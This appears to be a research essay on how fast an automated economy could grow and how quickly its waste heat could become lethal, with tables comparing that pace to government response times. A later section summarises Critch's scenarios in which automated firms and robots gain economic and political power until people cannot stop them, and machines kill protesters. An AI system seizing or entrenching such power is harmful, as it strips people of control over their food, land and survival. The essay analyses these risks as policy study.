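Binder gives no date for his main figure, which describes an economy after full automation. He thinks that could be decades away. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, commented, fairly, that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

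Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. If full automation came in 2045, both sides could be right. If it came in 2032, they would clearly disagree, because on Binder's account electricity output would double by about 2036 and again by 2038, while Moll and Imas expect the economy to take at least 14 years to double once. Even then, GDP might grow more slowly than electricity supply.

In an earlier review, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. That still seems right, but it leaves open how probable explosive growth is, and people's views on that seem to depend heavily on their starting beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common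 ground, perhaps because they began with different beliefs about the world rather than about AI.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet agreed in August 2026 on whether American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will happen, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the largest sum.

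At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to make money if the chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 is above 20 percent, and Moll's side if it is below. MacAskill's side could therefore take the bet while thinking such growth unlikely, as Moll's side does. The bet also doesn't test Binder's estimate, because full automation could arrive in 2034, after Moll and Ho had collected their winnings, and physical output could then double every year.

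## Waste heat from an economy that keeps doubling

An economy that doubled its machines every year would release about twice as much heat each year, unless the machines became more efficient. Growth this fast could do other damage, such as toxic pollution and the loss of farmland, but waste heat is the easiest harm to calculate all the way from barely measurable to lethal.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A computer chip turns its electricity into heat at once. A truck engine loses more than half the energy in its fuel as heat, and the rest moves the truck until friction, air resistance and the brakes turn it into heat as well. A little energy stays stored in refined metal or escapes into space as light, but not enough to matter. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, therefore treat waste heat as equal to energy use when they ask how long a civilisation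 on an Earth-like planet could keep growing. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko had already warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human activity would in less than 200 years be comparable with the energy arriving from the Sun.

Waste heat is separate from the greenhouse effect, in which gases such as carbon dioxide keep heat from escaping. The greenhouse gases people have added now warm the Earth nearly 70 times as strongly as waste heat does, so if an economy doubled by burning coal, carbon dioxide would cause trouble before waste heat did. But waste heat would remain even if all energy came from nuclear fission or fusion.

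### An energy balance for the Earth

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²), less than the 0.07 W/m² from natural radioactivity inside the planet. Balbi and Lingam calculate how much a given amount of waste heat warms the Earth by setting the heat the surface gains equal to the heat it loses:

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴.

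S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 W/m². Dividing by 4 spreads it over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. ε is the share of the ground's infrared radiation that the atmosphere absorbs, and half of what it absorbs comes back down. T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴). A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴. Q is the waste heat.

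Without waste heat, T is T₀, about 288 kelvins or 15 °C. Solving for the waste heat that produces a warming of ΔT removes ε and σ:

Q = S(1 − A)/4 × [(1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1].

The first factor is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 238 W/m². Warming the Earth by 0.1 °C therefore takes 0.33 W/m², warming it by 1 °C takes 3.3 W/m², and warming it by 10 °C takes 34.8 W/m².

The formula probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of heat released in the United States and western Europe, and it gave 0.36 °C where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also omits feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 W/m². The formula gives 1.1 °C of warming for that, but the usual estimates are 1.9 to 4.5 °C. If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, every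 level of warming comes one or two doublings sooner, but the number of doublings between a small warming and a large one hardly changes.

### How much warming is lethal

A resting human body produces about 100 watts of heat and dies if it can't get rid of it. Sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates, so researchers measure the danger by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, put the limit for survival at a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, because skin has to stay at or below 35 °C to draw heat out of a body at 37 °C. Above that limit, even someone resting naked in the shade, soaked and in a gale, would overheat within hours.

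In their data for 1999 to 2008, the highest wet-bulb temperatures were about 30 °C in the worst places and 26 to 27 °C in a typical place. In their climate model, these peaks rise by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. The worst places would therefore reach 35 °C after about 7 °C of global warming, and the places where most people now live would reach it after 11 or 12 °C.

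This section treats ten degrees, which lies between the two, as the catastrophic level. Sherwood and Huber expect it to nearly halve the habitable land. It would not kill everyone, since mammals lived through a period when the world was perhaps 10 °C warmer than today, and an economy that doubled every year could presumably afford air conditioning for everybody. But people would have to stay indoors during the worst heat, a power failure could kill them, and air conditioning would not protect wild animals or most crops.

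Later experiments suggest that people overheat at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35 °C. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, used laboratory measurements in which healthy young adults doing very light activity began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C in humid air, and lower in hot, dry air. Rizk reports in *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* that University of Ottawa researchers put 12 volunteers in conditions just above the volunteers' estimated limits for up to nine hours. The volunteers' body temperatures kept climbing, and many could not finish.

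These are limits for keeping a steady body temperature, and crossing them does not kill immediately. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review, argues that they refine the 35 °C limit rather than contradict it, because real people wear clothes, move about and are rarely in gale-force wind. By contrast, three of the four models in *HomoTherm* put the survival limit above 37 °C for a person who could sweat without restriction, partly because they allow skin temperature to rise above 35 °C.

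Deaths in heatwaves support the lower limits. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) describes a study of six heatwaves that killed thousands of people without approaching a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. According to a newer model that accounts for age, all six included periods that older people could not survive without shade, and the heatwaves in Larkana in 2015 and Phoenix in 2023 included periods that they could not survive even in shade.

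Vecellio and colleagues estimate that, at 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days each year above the measured limits of heat tolerance. About 1.2 °C of that warming has already happened. Waste heat of 9.4 W/m² could supply the other 2.8 °C, and that is 1.9 doublings below the level for 10 °C. Even a large disagreement about how much heat the body can bear therefore changes the threshold by less than two doublings of waste heat.

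### How much warming is detectable

The world's average temperature varies by 0.1 to 0.2 °C from year to year, mainly because El Niño and La Niña shift heat between the Pacific Ocean and the air. The smallest lasting rise that scientists could detect is about 0.1 °C, and only by averaging several years of thermometer readings.

A multi-year average understates a harm that doubles every year, because the harm was much smaller in the earlier years. A five-year average would reach 0.1 °C only when the warming in the latest year was already 0.26 °C, about 1.4 doublings after the yearly figure passed 0.1 °C. Scientists would also have to separate waste heat from greenhouse gases, which would still be adding at least eight times as much.

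*Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that data centres warm their surroundings up to six miles away. That matters to the people who live there, but the same heat spread over the whole planet is far too small to measure.

Governments and companies already measure their energy use, and the physics for predicting the resulting warming is better established than the ozone chemistry was in 1974. Today's waste heat of 0.04 W/m² is about 0.1 percent of the level that would warm the Earth by 10 °C. Energy records therefore make the harm detectable about three doublings before thermometers would show 0.1 °C of warming.

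### From doublings to years

The table starts from today's 0.04 W/m² and assumes that all the world's energy use grows at the same steady rate. The 6 °C and 42 °C rows are two more thresholds from Balbi and Lingam, who cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could make much of the world's wildlife collapse, and at about 42 °C the planet could begin to lose its water.

| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings from today | Years, doubling every 30 years | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every year |
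|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0.33 | 3.0 | 91 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 °C | 3.3 | 6.4 | 191 | 13 | 6.4 |
| 6 °C | 20.5 | 9.0 | 270 | 18 | 9.0 |
| 10 °C | 34.8 | 9.8 | 293 | 20 | 9.8 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 12.1 | 362 | 24 | 12.1 |

The warming grows from 0.1 °C, when it is first measurable, to 10 °C, when it is lethal, in 6.7 doublings. That takes about 200 years, or several generations, if energy use doubles every 30 years, 13 years if it doubles every two years, and less than seven years if it doubles every year.

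An economy may not be able to double every year, and it would not start at that speed. On Binder's path from today's mix of industries, electricity output takes 7.7 years to double three times. An automated economy would also start as a small part of the world economy. If it began with one percent of today's energy use, it would need 6.6 doublings to match the rest. These delays postpone the first measurable warming, but they don't lengthen the time between that and the lethal level.

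At 1 percent growth a year, energy use doubles every 70 years, and the formula gives 10 °C of warming 680 years from today. Balbi and Lingam found that a planet growing at this rate would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. Starting from the energy use of 1800, their formula gives 6 °C of warming after 970 years and 42 °C after 1,180, so 1,000 years is right as a round number.

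A second calculation in the same paper, of the most waste heat a planet can take before it loses its liquid water, seems to contain a unit error. It implies a limit of 0.6 to 2 W/m² for Earth-sized planets, which would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 °C under the main formula.

### Heat hidden in the ocean

The energy balance gives the temperature the Earth would eventually reach if waste heat stayed constant. Before that, the ocean has to warm up. If C is the heat needed to warm each square metre of the Earth by one degree, and λ is the extra heat it loses to space for each degree of warming, the temperature follows

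C × dΔT/dt = Q − λΔT.

When Q grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, the warming settles at

ΔT = Q/(λ + gC),

where it would eventually have been Q/λ. From the energy balance, λ is 3.3 W/m² per degree. If the heat reaches only the top 50 metres of the ocean, C is about 4.6 watt-years per square metre per degree. With yearly doubling, g is 0.69 and gC is 3.2, so the warming at any moment is about half of what the current waste heat will eventually cause. The temperature runs one doubling behind.

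The delay is similar at other growth rates, a little over one year whether energy use doubles every two years or every 30. With a 30-year doubling time, that is a tiny fraction of a doubling. The delay is longer if heat sinks deeper than 50 metres. A heat capacity that fits decades of slow warming is about six times as large, and with energy use doubling every year, it would put the temperature almost three doublings behind. But heat that doubles every year has little time to sink, so the delay is probably closer to one doubling.

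The delay postpones the first measurable warming and the lethal warming by the same amount, but it still leaves people less time to act between them. When thermometers showed 5 °C of warming, the Earth would already be on its way to 10 °C even if nobody built another machine. People would have to stop the growth one doubling earlier, which cuts the 6.7 doublings to 5.7. With the five-year averages as well, someone who relied on thermometers would have a little over four years to stop an economy that doubled every year, compared with 9.8 years for someone who acted on the energy ledger.

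Unlike CFCs, waste heat does not build up in the air for decades, so it is easier to undo in that respect. If people switched off half the machines, half the heat would stop that day and the surface would start to cool within a few years. But people and companies would have to be willing to switch off machines they depend on.

### Solar power and efficiency

Energy from the Sun, wind and rivers is already part of the Earth's heat balance. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats solar and wind power for computing as thermally safe for this reason. This is roughly right for wind, but solar panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb sunlight that the Earth would have reflected into space.

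By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the added heat per unit of energy is

(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ),

where Aₛ is the share of light the panels reflect. For perfectly black panels this is 0.3, a saving of 1.7 doublings compared with burning fuel. But the formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Real ones turn about a fifth of the sunlight that hits them into electricity. If they reflect a tenth of the light where the surface used to reflect three-tenths, they absorb an extra fifth, so each unit of electricity adds one unit of heat. A nuclear plant releases about three, since it turns only a third of its heat into electricity. Switching from nuclear to solar power would therefore gain 1.6 doublings, and more if the panels stood on dark ground.

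Such panels would have to cover at least half of the Earth, oceans included, to supply 35 W/m² of electricity. A solar-powered economy would run short of land well before its waste heat became lethal.

More efficient machines also allow a fixed number of extra doublings. Halving the energy needed for each unit of output allows output to double once more without using more energy. If efficiency doubled every five years while output doubled every year, energy use would still double every 15 months.

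### Two 2026 papers on heat from AI

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that people would be dead long before that. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that the same growth would warm the Earth by 10 °C in 45 years.

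But Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent growth rate of data centres, 15 percent a year, to all the world's energy use from the first year. By their figures, data centres use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Even if data centres used 1.5 percent of all energy, they would release only 0.0006 W/m² of heat, which, growing at 15 percent a year, would take 73 years to warm the Earth by 10 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith also start from the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect, about −18 °C, which makes their time to boiling slightly too long.

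*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a second preprint by Zhu and Zhu, gives a much shorter deadline. It proposes AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", a limit beyond which human activity could destabilise the Earth, and warns that accumulating heat will breach critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years. The threshold is 1.5 °C of total warming, which is 0.3 °C away. Warming the Earth by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate the remaining warming would take about 6.5 years.

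The calculation does not include any growth in heat from AI. The yearly gain of 1.36 W/m² is the difference between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses to space. Greenhouse gases cause most of it, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present. All human waste heat equals 3 percent of the gain, and heat from data centres equals less than 0.05 percent. The 403 large American data centres described in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or 0.00002 W/m². If the heat from all data centres doubled every year for the next 6.5 years, it would supply less than one percent of the 1.42 × 10²³ joules.

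Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which uncontrolled AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to average 10 to 21 times humanity's current energy use over that period. Warming of 1.5 °C is also not lethal, though it may set off other damage.

Their figure would be close to right if all human energy use, and not just AI's, began doubling every year today. By the same method, waste heat alone would then supply the 1.42 × 10²³ joules in 7.3 years.

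## What share of the warning an automated economy would leave

A harm that people notice at one percent of its catastrophic level has 6.64 doublings to go. If it doubles every T years and people need L years to stop its growth, the share of the warning they have left over is

1 − L/(6.64 × T).

One percent is a fair detection threshold for waste heat, because thermometers could first detect the warming at about that level. The table applies the lags from earlier cases to harms that double every year, every two years and every 20 years. A negative share means the response comes too late.

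| Response lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (COVID-19, from Riley's paper until the lockdown could relieve intensive care) | 99% (6.5 years) | 99% (13 years) | almost 100% (133 years) |
| 5.3 years (EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement) | 20% (1.3 years) | 60% (8.0 years) | 96% (128 years) |
| 13.2 years (CFCs, from the prediction to the Montreal Protocol) | −99% (6.6 years late) | 1% (1 month) | 90% (120 years) |
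| 26 years (CFCs, from the prediction to the peak in the stratosphere) | −291% (19 years late) | −96% (13 years late) | 80% (107 years) |

If an automated economy doubled every year, governments that acted as fast as the EU did on AI would have a fifth of the warning time left, while governments that acted as slowly as they did on CFCs would have none. If it doubled every 20 years, both would have more than a century left.

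Even stopping in time would leave serious harm. After 5.3 yearly doublings, the harm is 39 percent of the catastrophic level. For waste heat, that means about 4 °C of warming on top of what greenhouse gases cause.

These lags are debatable. The 5.3-year lag is probably optimistic, because the AI Act does not try to stop anything from growing, and a law that did would meet far more resistance. People may respond faster to a faster threat. Britain took only five weeks to respond to COVID-19, though that was still almost 12 doublings at the early rate of one every three days. But France took three and a half years to ban the Mediterranean seaweed, even though it doubled every few months.

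### Growth that speeds up

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Forethought expects it to shrink as robots become cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings, or about three if robots follow the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings after detection take a year each, the next three take six months each and the last 0.64 of a doubling runs at three months per doubling, the warning time is

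3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 4.7 years.

If the growth rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the warning time is only 3.4 years. The next table uses steps.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Warning time | Left over after a 5.3-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate stays constant | 6.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 4.7 years | 0.6 years late |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years late |

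With three doublings, the last one, from half the catastrophic level to the full level, takes four months. An official who measured the doubling time correctly at detection and made no arithmetic error would still expect the catastrophe two years too late. The cause would be faster growth after detection, not exponential growth bias. Cotra's forecast of AI progress failed in the same way, because the trend she extended had sped up.

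For waste heat, growth could start accelerating well before any warming was measurable. If the economy started from today's energy use with yearly doublings and accelerated at the same pace, it would reach 10 °C of warming in 5.3 years instead of 9.8. Warming would be measurable for only the last 2.3 of those 5.3 years.

Acceleration also makes early detection more valuable, because the early doublings take the longest. A detector ten times as sensitive adds 3.3 years of warning if growth is a steady doubling every year, and 7.3 years if growth had already been accelerating. The time needed to construct buildings and install machines would probably stop the acceleration eventually, but Binder's lowest estimates for an economy that adapts its methods are a doubling every four to eight months.

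### When people see the harm and can't stop it

All these figures assume that people can still stop the growth once they decide to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways humanity could die out, none of them inevitable. In one of them, nobody intends to kill everyone, but people can no longer stop the growth.

In the story, robots become common from 2027, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 they do almost all the work and buy most of what the economy produces, and people become a minority of voters. In more and more regions, owners then earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops. Food runs short, and pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises in some places. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left. Some turn to violence,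 and machines kill them. Most of the others starve within a few years after farming ends.

The story's dates are too early. It has robots making up about 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027, or about 200,000 robots in a city of ten million people. By Forethought's count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots worldwide by 2025. But the argument depends on the order of events, and people in the story lose their power before food runs short. After that, the response lag is infinite, so no doubling time, however long, would give them enough time to act.

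The pressure on farmland is physically plausible. A solar panel in a sunny place yields very roughly 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so meeting today's energy use would take about half a million square kilometres of panels. After five doublings, it would take 16 million, about as much as all the world's cropland. Waste heat, by comparison, takes nearly ten doublings to become lethal. The panels could go in deserts or at sea instead if someone had the power to require it.

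Critch had already described how people might lose that power in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post about competing automated firms. In the post's scenario, companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anything from outside. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a case against them because American antitrust law is based on whether consumers are worse off. Eventually everyone realises that the firms are destroying the soil, water and air that people need, but by then people depend on the firms and the factories are well defended.

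In one version, regulators do better and demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but governments can't do it without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for a living.

A faster version ends with factories that each build five more a day. Their number would double about every nine hours and go from one percent of a catastrophic level to the full level in less than three days. No estimate based on real factories comes near that speed. More usefully, this version has governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the firms give people free houses and seem to be doing good.

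By the end of these stories, everyone can see what is coming. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post, Critch estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He gives a further 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first very capable systems. He expects the gradual version because a growing and increasingly powerful share of people would accept it. Understanding exponential growth would not change their minds.

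Exponential growth bias could still matter earlier, while people are deciding whether machines may own land or vote. They would have to picture how large a sector that is now one percent of the economy would be after six or seven doublings. If everything else stayed the same, an automated economy that began with one percent of today's energy use would need more than nine doublings before thermometers could detect its heat. By then it would use seven times as much energy as everything else. If power follows economic size, people who wait to detect the harm will have lost most of their power before they do.

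The stories are weakest in their account of the owners, who need food and air like everyone else. Competition explains why each firm automates better than it explains why no owner would set aside a small part of an enormous output to keep people alive. If that took one percent of what a firm could otherwise reinvest, and its output would otherwise double every year, the firm would be only 7 percent smaller after ten years than a rival that set nothing aside. Such a small disadvantage doesn't force anyone to let people starve. Owners could still lose control of their firms for other reasons, or simply not care about people who own nothing.

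### Acting on the growth before the harm

People would have years of warning before the harm, because they would see the growth itself. Nobody could hide thousands of new power stations, and energy records would show the rising heat about three doublings before thermometers did. The early doublings would also be slow. On Binder's path from today's mix of industries, the first three doublings of electricity output take 7.7 years. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, warming would reach 10 °C 14.4 years after the boom began.

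A response that began with the boom and took 5.3 years would finish nine years before the catastrophe. One that took 13.2 years, as the Montreal Protocol did, would finish a year before it, or almost a year too late if growth accelerated after the first three doublings. This is the strongest optimistic argument, because starting with the boom would turn a hopeless case into a close one without better technology or faster diplomacy.

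But governments would have to act against what looked like prosperity. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would bid for machinery and building workers. He thinks factories might well hire more people while the boom lasted. Voters would see plenty of jobs, and the case for slowing down would rest on a forecast that many economists reject. Molina and Rowland also had only a forecast in 1974, but they were asking people to give up spray cans, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing an economic boom.

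MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect similar trouble with AI research, where each step may be too small to convince everyone that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A trigger for physical growth could be the first year world electricity output rises by 15 percent. That rate is a little slower than a doubling every four years, so on a path like Binder's the trigger would go off during the first doubling. It should be a yearly rate because waiting to see a complete doubling would take four years.

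California's quick response to the seaweed shows that deciding in advance can work, because the United States had already listed the plant as a noxious weed. But nobody in California made money from the seaweed. Companies and governments that profited from an industrial boom would press to raise the trigger as soon as growth came near it.

### Faster institutions with AI's help

Governments would also have much better AI than they had in 2020 or 1987. It could forecast the growth, draft the rules, look for terms that rival countries would accept and help check whether they complied. The EU needed 3.3 of its 5.3 years to bring the AI Act into force. If AI had halved those 3.3 years, the total lag would have been 3.7 years. For a harm that doubles every year, this would leave 45 percent of the warning instead of 20 percent. If growth accelerated after every three doublings, the response would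 come a year early instead of seven months late.

The two-year wait between entry into force and enforcement would have remained, because lawmakers wrote it into the Act. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example from the pandemic. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the rules require at least 15 days' notice. That notice period stays the same even if AI can read the trial data in minutes.

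They also point out that faster technology has the same effect as slower people. If progress speeds up tenfold and people don't, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The warning formula gives the same result, since the share left over depends only on the ratio of L to T. If AI halves both the time a government needs and the doubling time of the economy, the government gains nothing. AI may well speed up the economy more than it speeds up government, because companies can adopt it without a vote.

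*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is mainly about which problems people can leave until AI is far more capable. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, can wait because AI will soon do it much faster. Other problems can't wait, because they arise before AI is good enough to help or can be solved only while an opportunity is still open. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and even very capable AI might not shorten that much.

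By this test, much of the detailed work on an automated economy can wait, such as setting how many watts each country may release and designing the instruments to check it. Decisions about who holds power should come earlier. Governments need the legal authority to halt construction before they want to use it, and they need to decide whether machines may own land before machines own much of it.

Agreements between rivals should also come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China might both promise now to share the gains from advanced AI, because a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources is worth more to each than a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the winner would also have little reason to keep the promise unless the other side could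 verify and enforce it.

A commenter on Critch's 2024 post was more hopeful, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, but that they still need to agree on where things are heading and which policies would help. The commenter thought AI could help them reach agreement faster, and that a gradual decline would leave years to use it. This argument is strong if people are confused, but weaker if they understand the danger and disagree about what to sacrifice to avoid it, as British ministers seem to have done in the autumn of 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people surrounded by persuasive AI might become harder to persuade of anything, including things that are true.

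### Growth that stops by itself

An automated economy might also stop growing before it did any great harm, though nobody should be highly confident that it would. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in their review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

Growth would also have to stop in time. For waste heat, that means within about nine doublings of today's energy use, or within five if solar panels displaced crops. Energy is unlikely to run out by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could use 100 times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. The 2 percent figure assumes strong sunlight and no losses. If the panels produced 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover about a seventh of the oceans, which is still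 physically possible.

Forethought expects a limit of about 100 trillion humanoid robots, running on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They would use about 20 watts per square metre of the planet. If their solar panels added as much heat as the ones in the waste-heat calculation, the robots would warm the Earth by nearly 6 °C, which might be enough to destroy much of the world's wildlife. Forethought notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced much more energy than it gets from the Sun. But heat equal to only 15 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm it by 10 °C.

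The seaweed did collapse on its own, but only after it had spread over thousands of hectares, and nobody predicted when it would happen. A government that relied on growth stalling on its own would be taking the same risk with a much larger harm.

### The input that matters most

The last table starts from a harm that doubles every year, a detection threshold of one percent and a lag of 5.3 years. With these inputs, 1.3 years of warning remain, or 20 percent of the total. The table then changes one input at a time by a factor of two.

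| Input | Twice as good | Half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 31% (2.3 years) | 6% (0.3 years) |
| Response lag | 60% (4.0 years) | −60% (4.0 years late) |
| Doubling time | 60% (8.0 years) | −60% (2.0 years late) |

Better detection helps least. Halving the lag leaves the same share of the warning as doubling the doubling time does, but slower growth gives people twice as many years to act.

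Growth could be slower without making people poorer. By Binder's figures, if only half of the economy's output were reinvested and the other half went to people, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every year. This slower growth alone would leave 5.8 years to spare, or 52 percent of the warning.

But nearly every country would have to take part. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, builders would move next door, and that if the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Forethought's summary of his interview with Moorhouse says that competition makes restraint unstable. Binder may underestimate how far frightened governments will go, since most of them closed much of their economies in 2020. But those closures were temporary, and no country could have taken over the world economy by staying open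 a few weeks longer.

The ability to enforce a decision therefore matters more than any of the three numbers. Suppose governments halt growth 5.3 years after detection, when the harm is at 39 percent of the catastrophic level, but a tenth of the world's machines stay outside the agreement and keep doubling every year. The catastrophe then comes 9.3 years after detection instead of 6.6, or 7.3 years after if half the machines stay outside. To delay it until ten years after the halt, the agreement would have to cover all but 0.15 percent of the machines.

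The countries that stopped could use the extra time to get the others to stop too, but they would have to be quick. If the others started with a tenth of the machines and kept doubling them every year, they would have more than everyone else combined after a little over three years.
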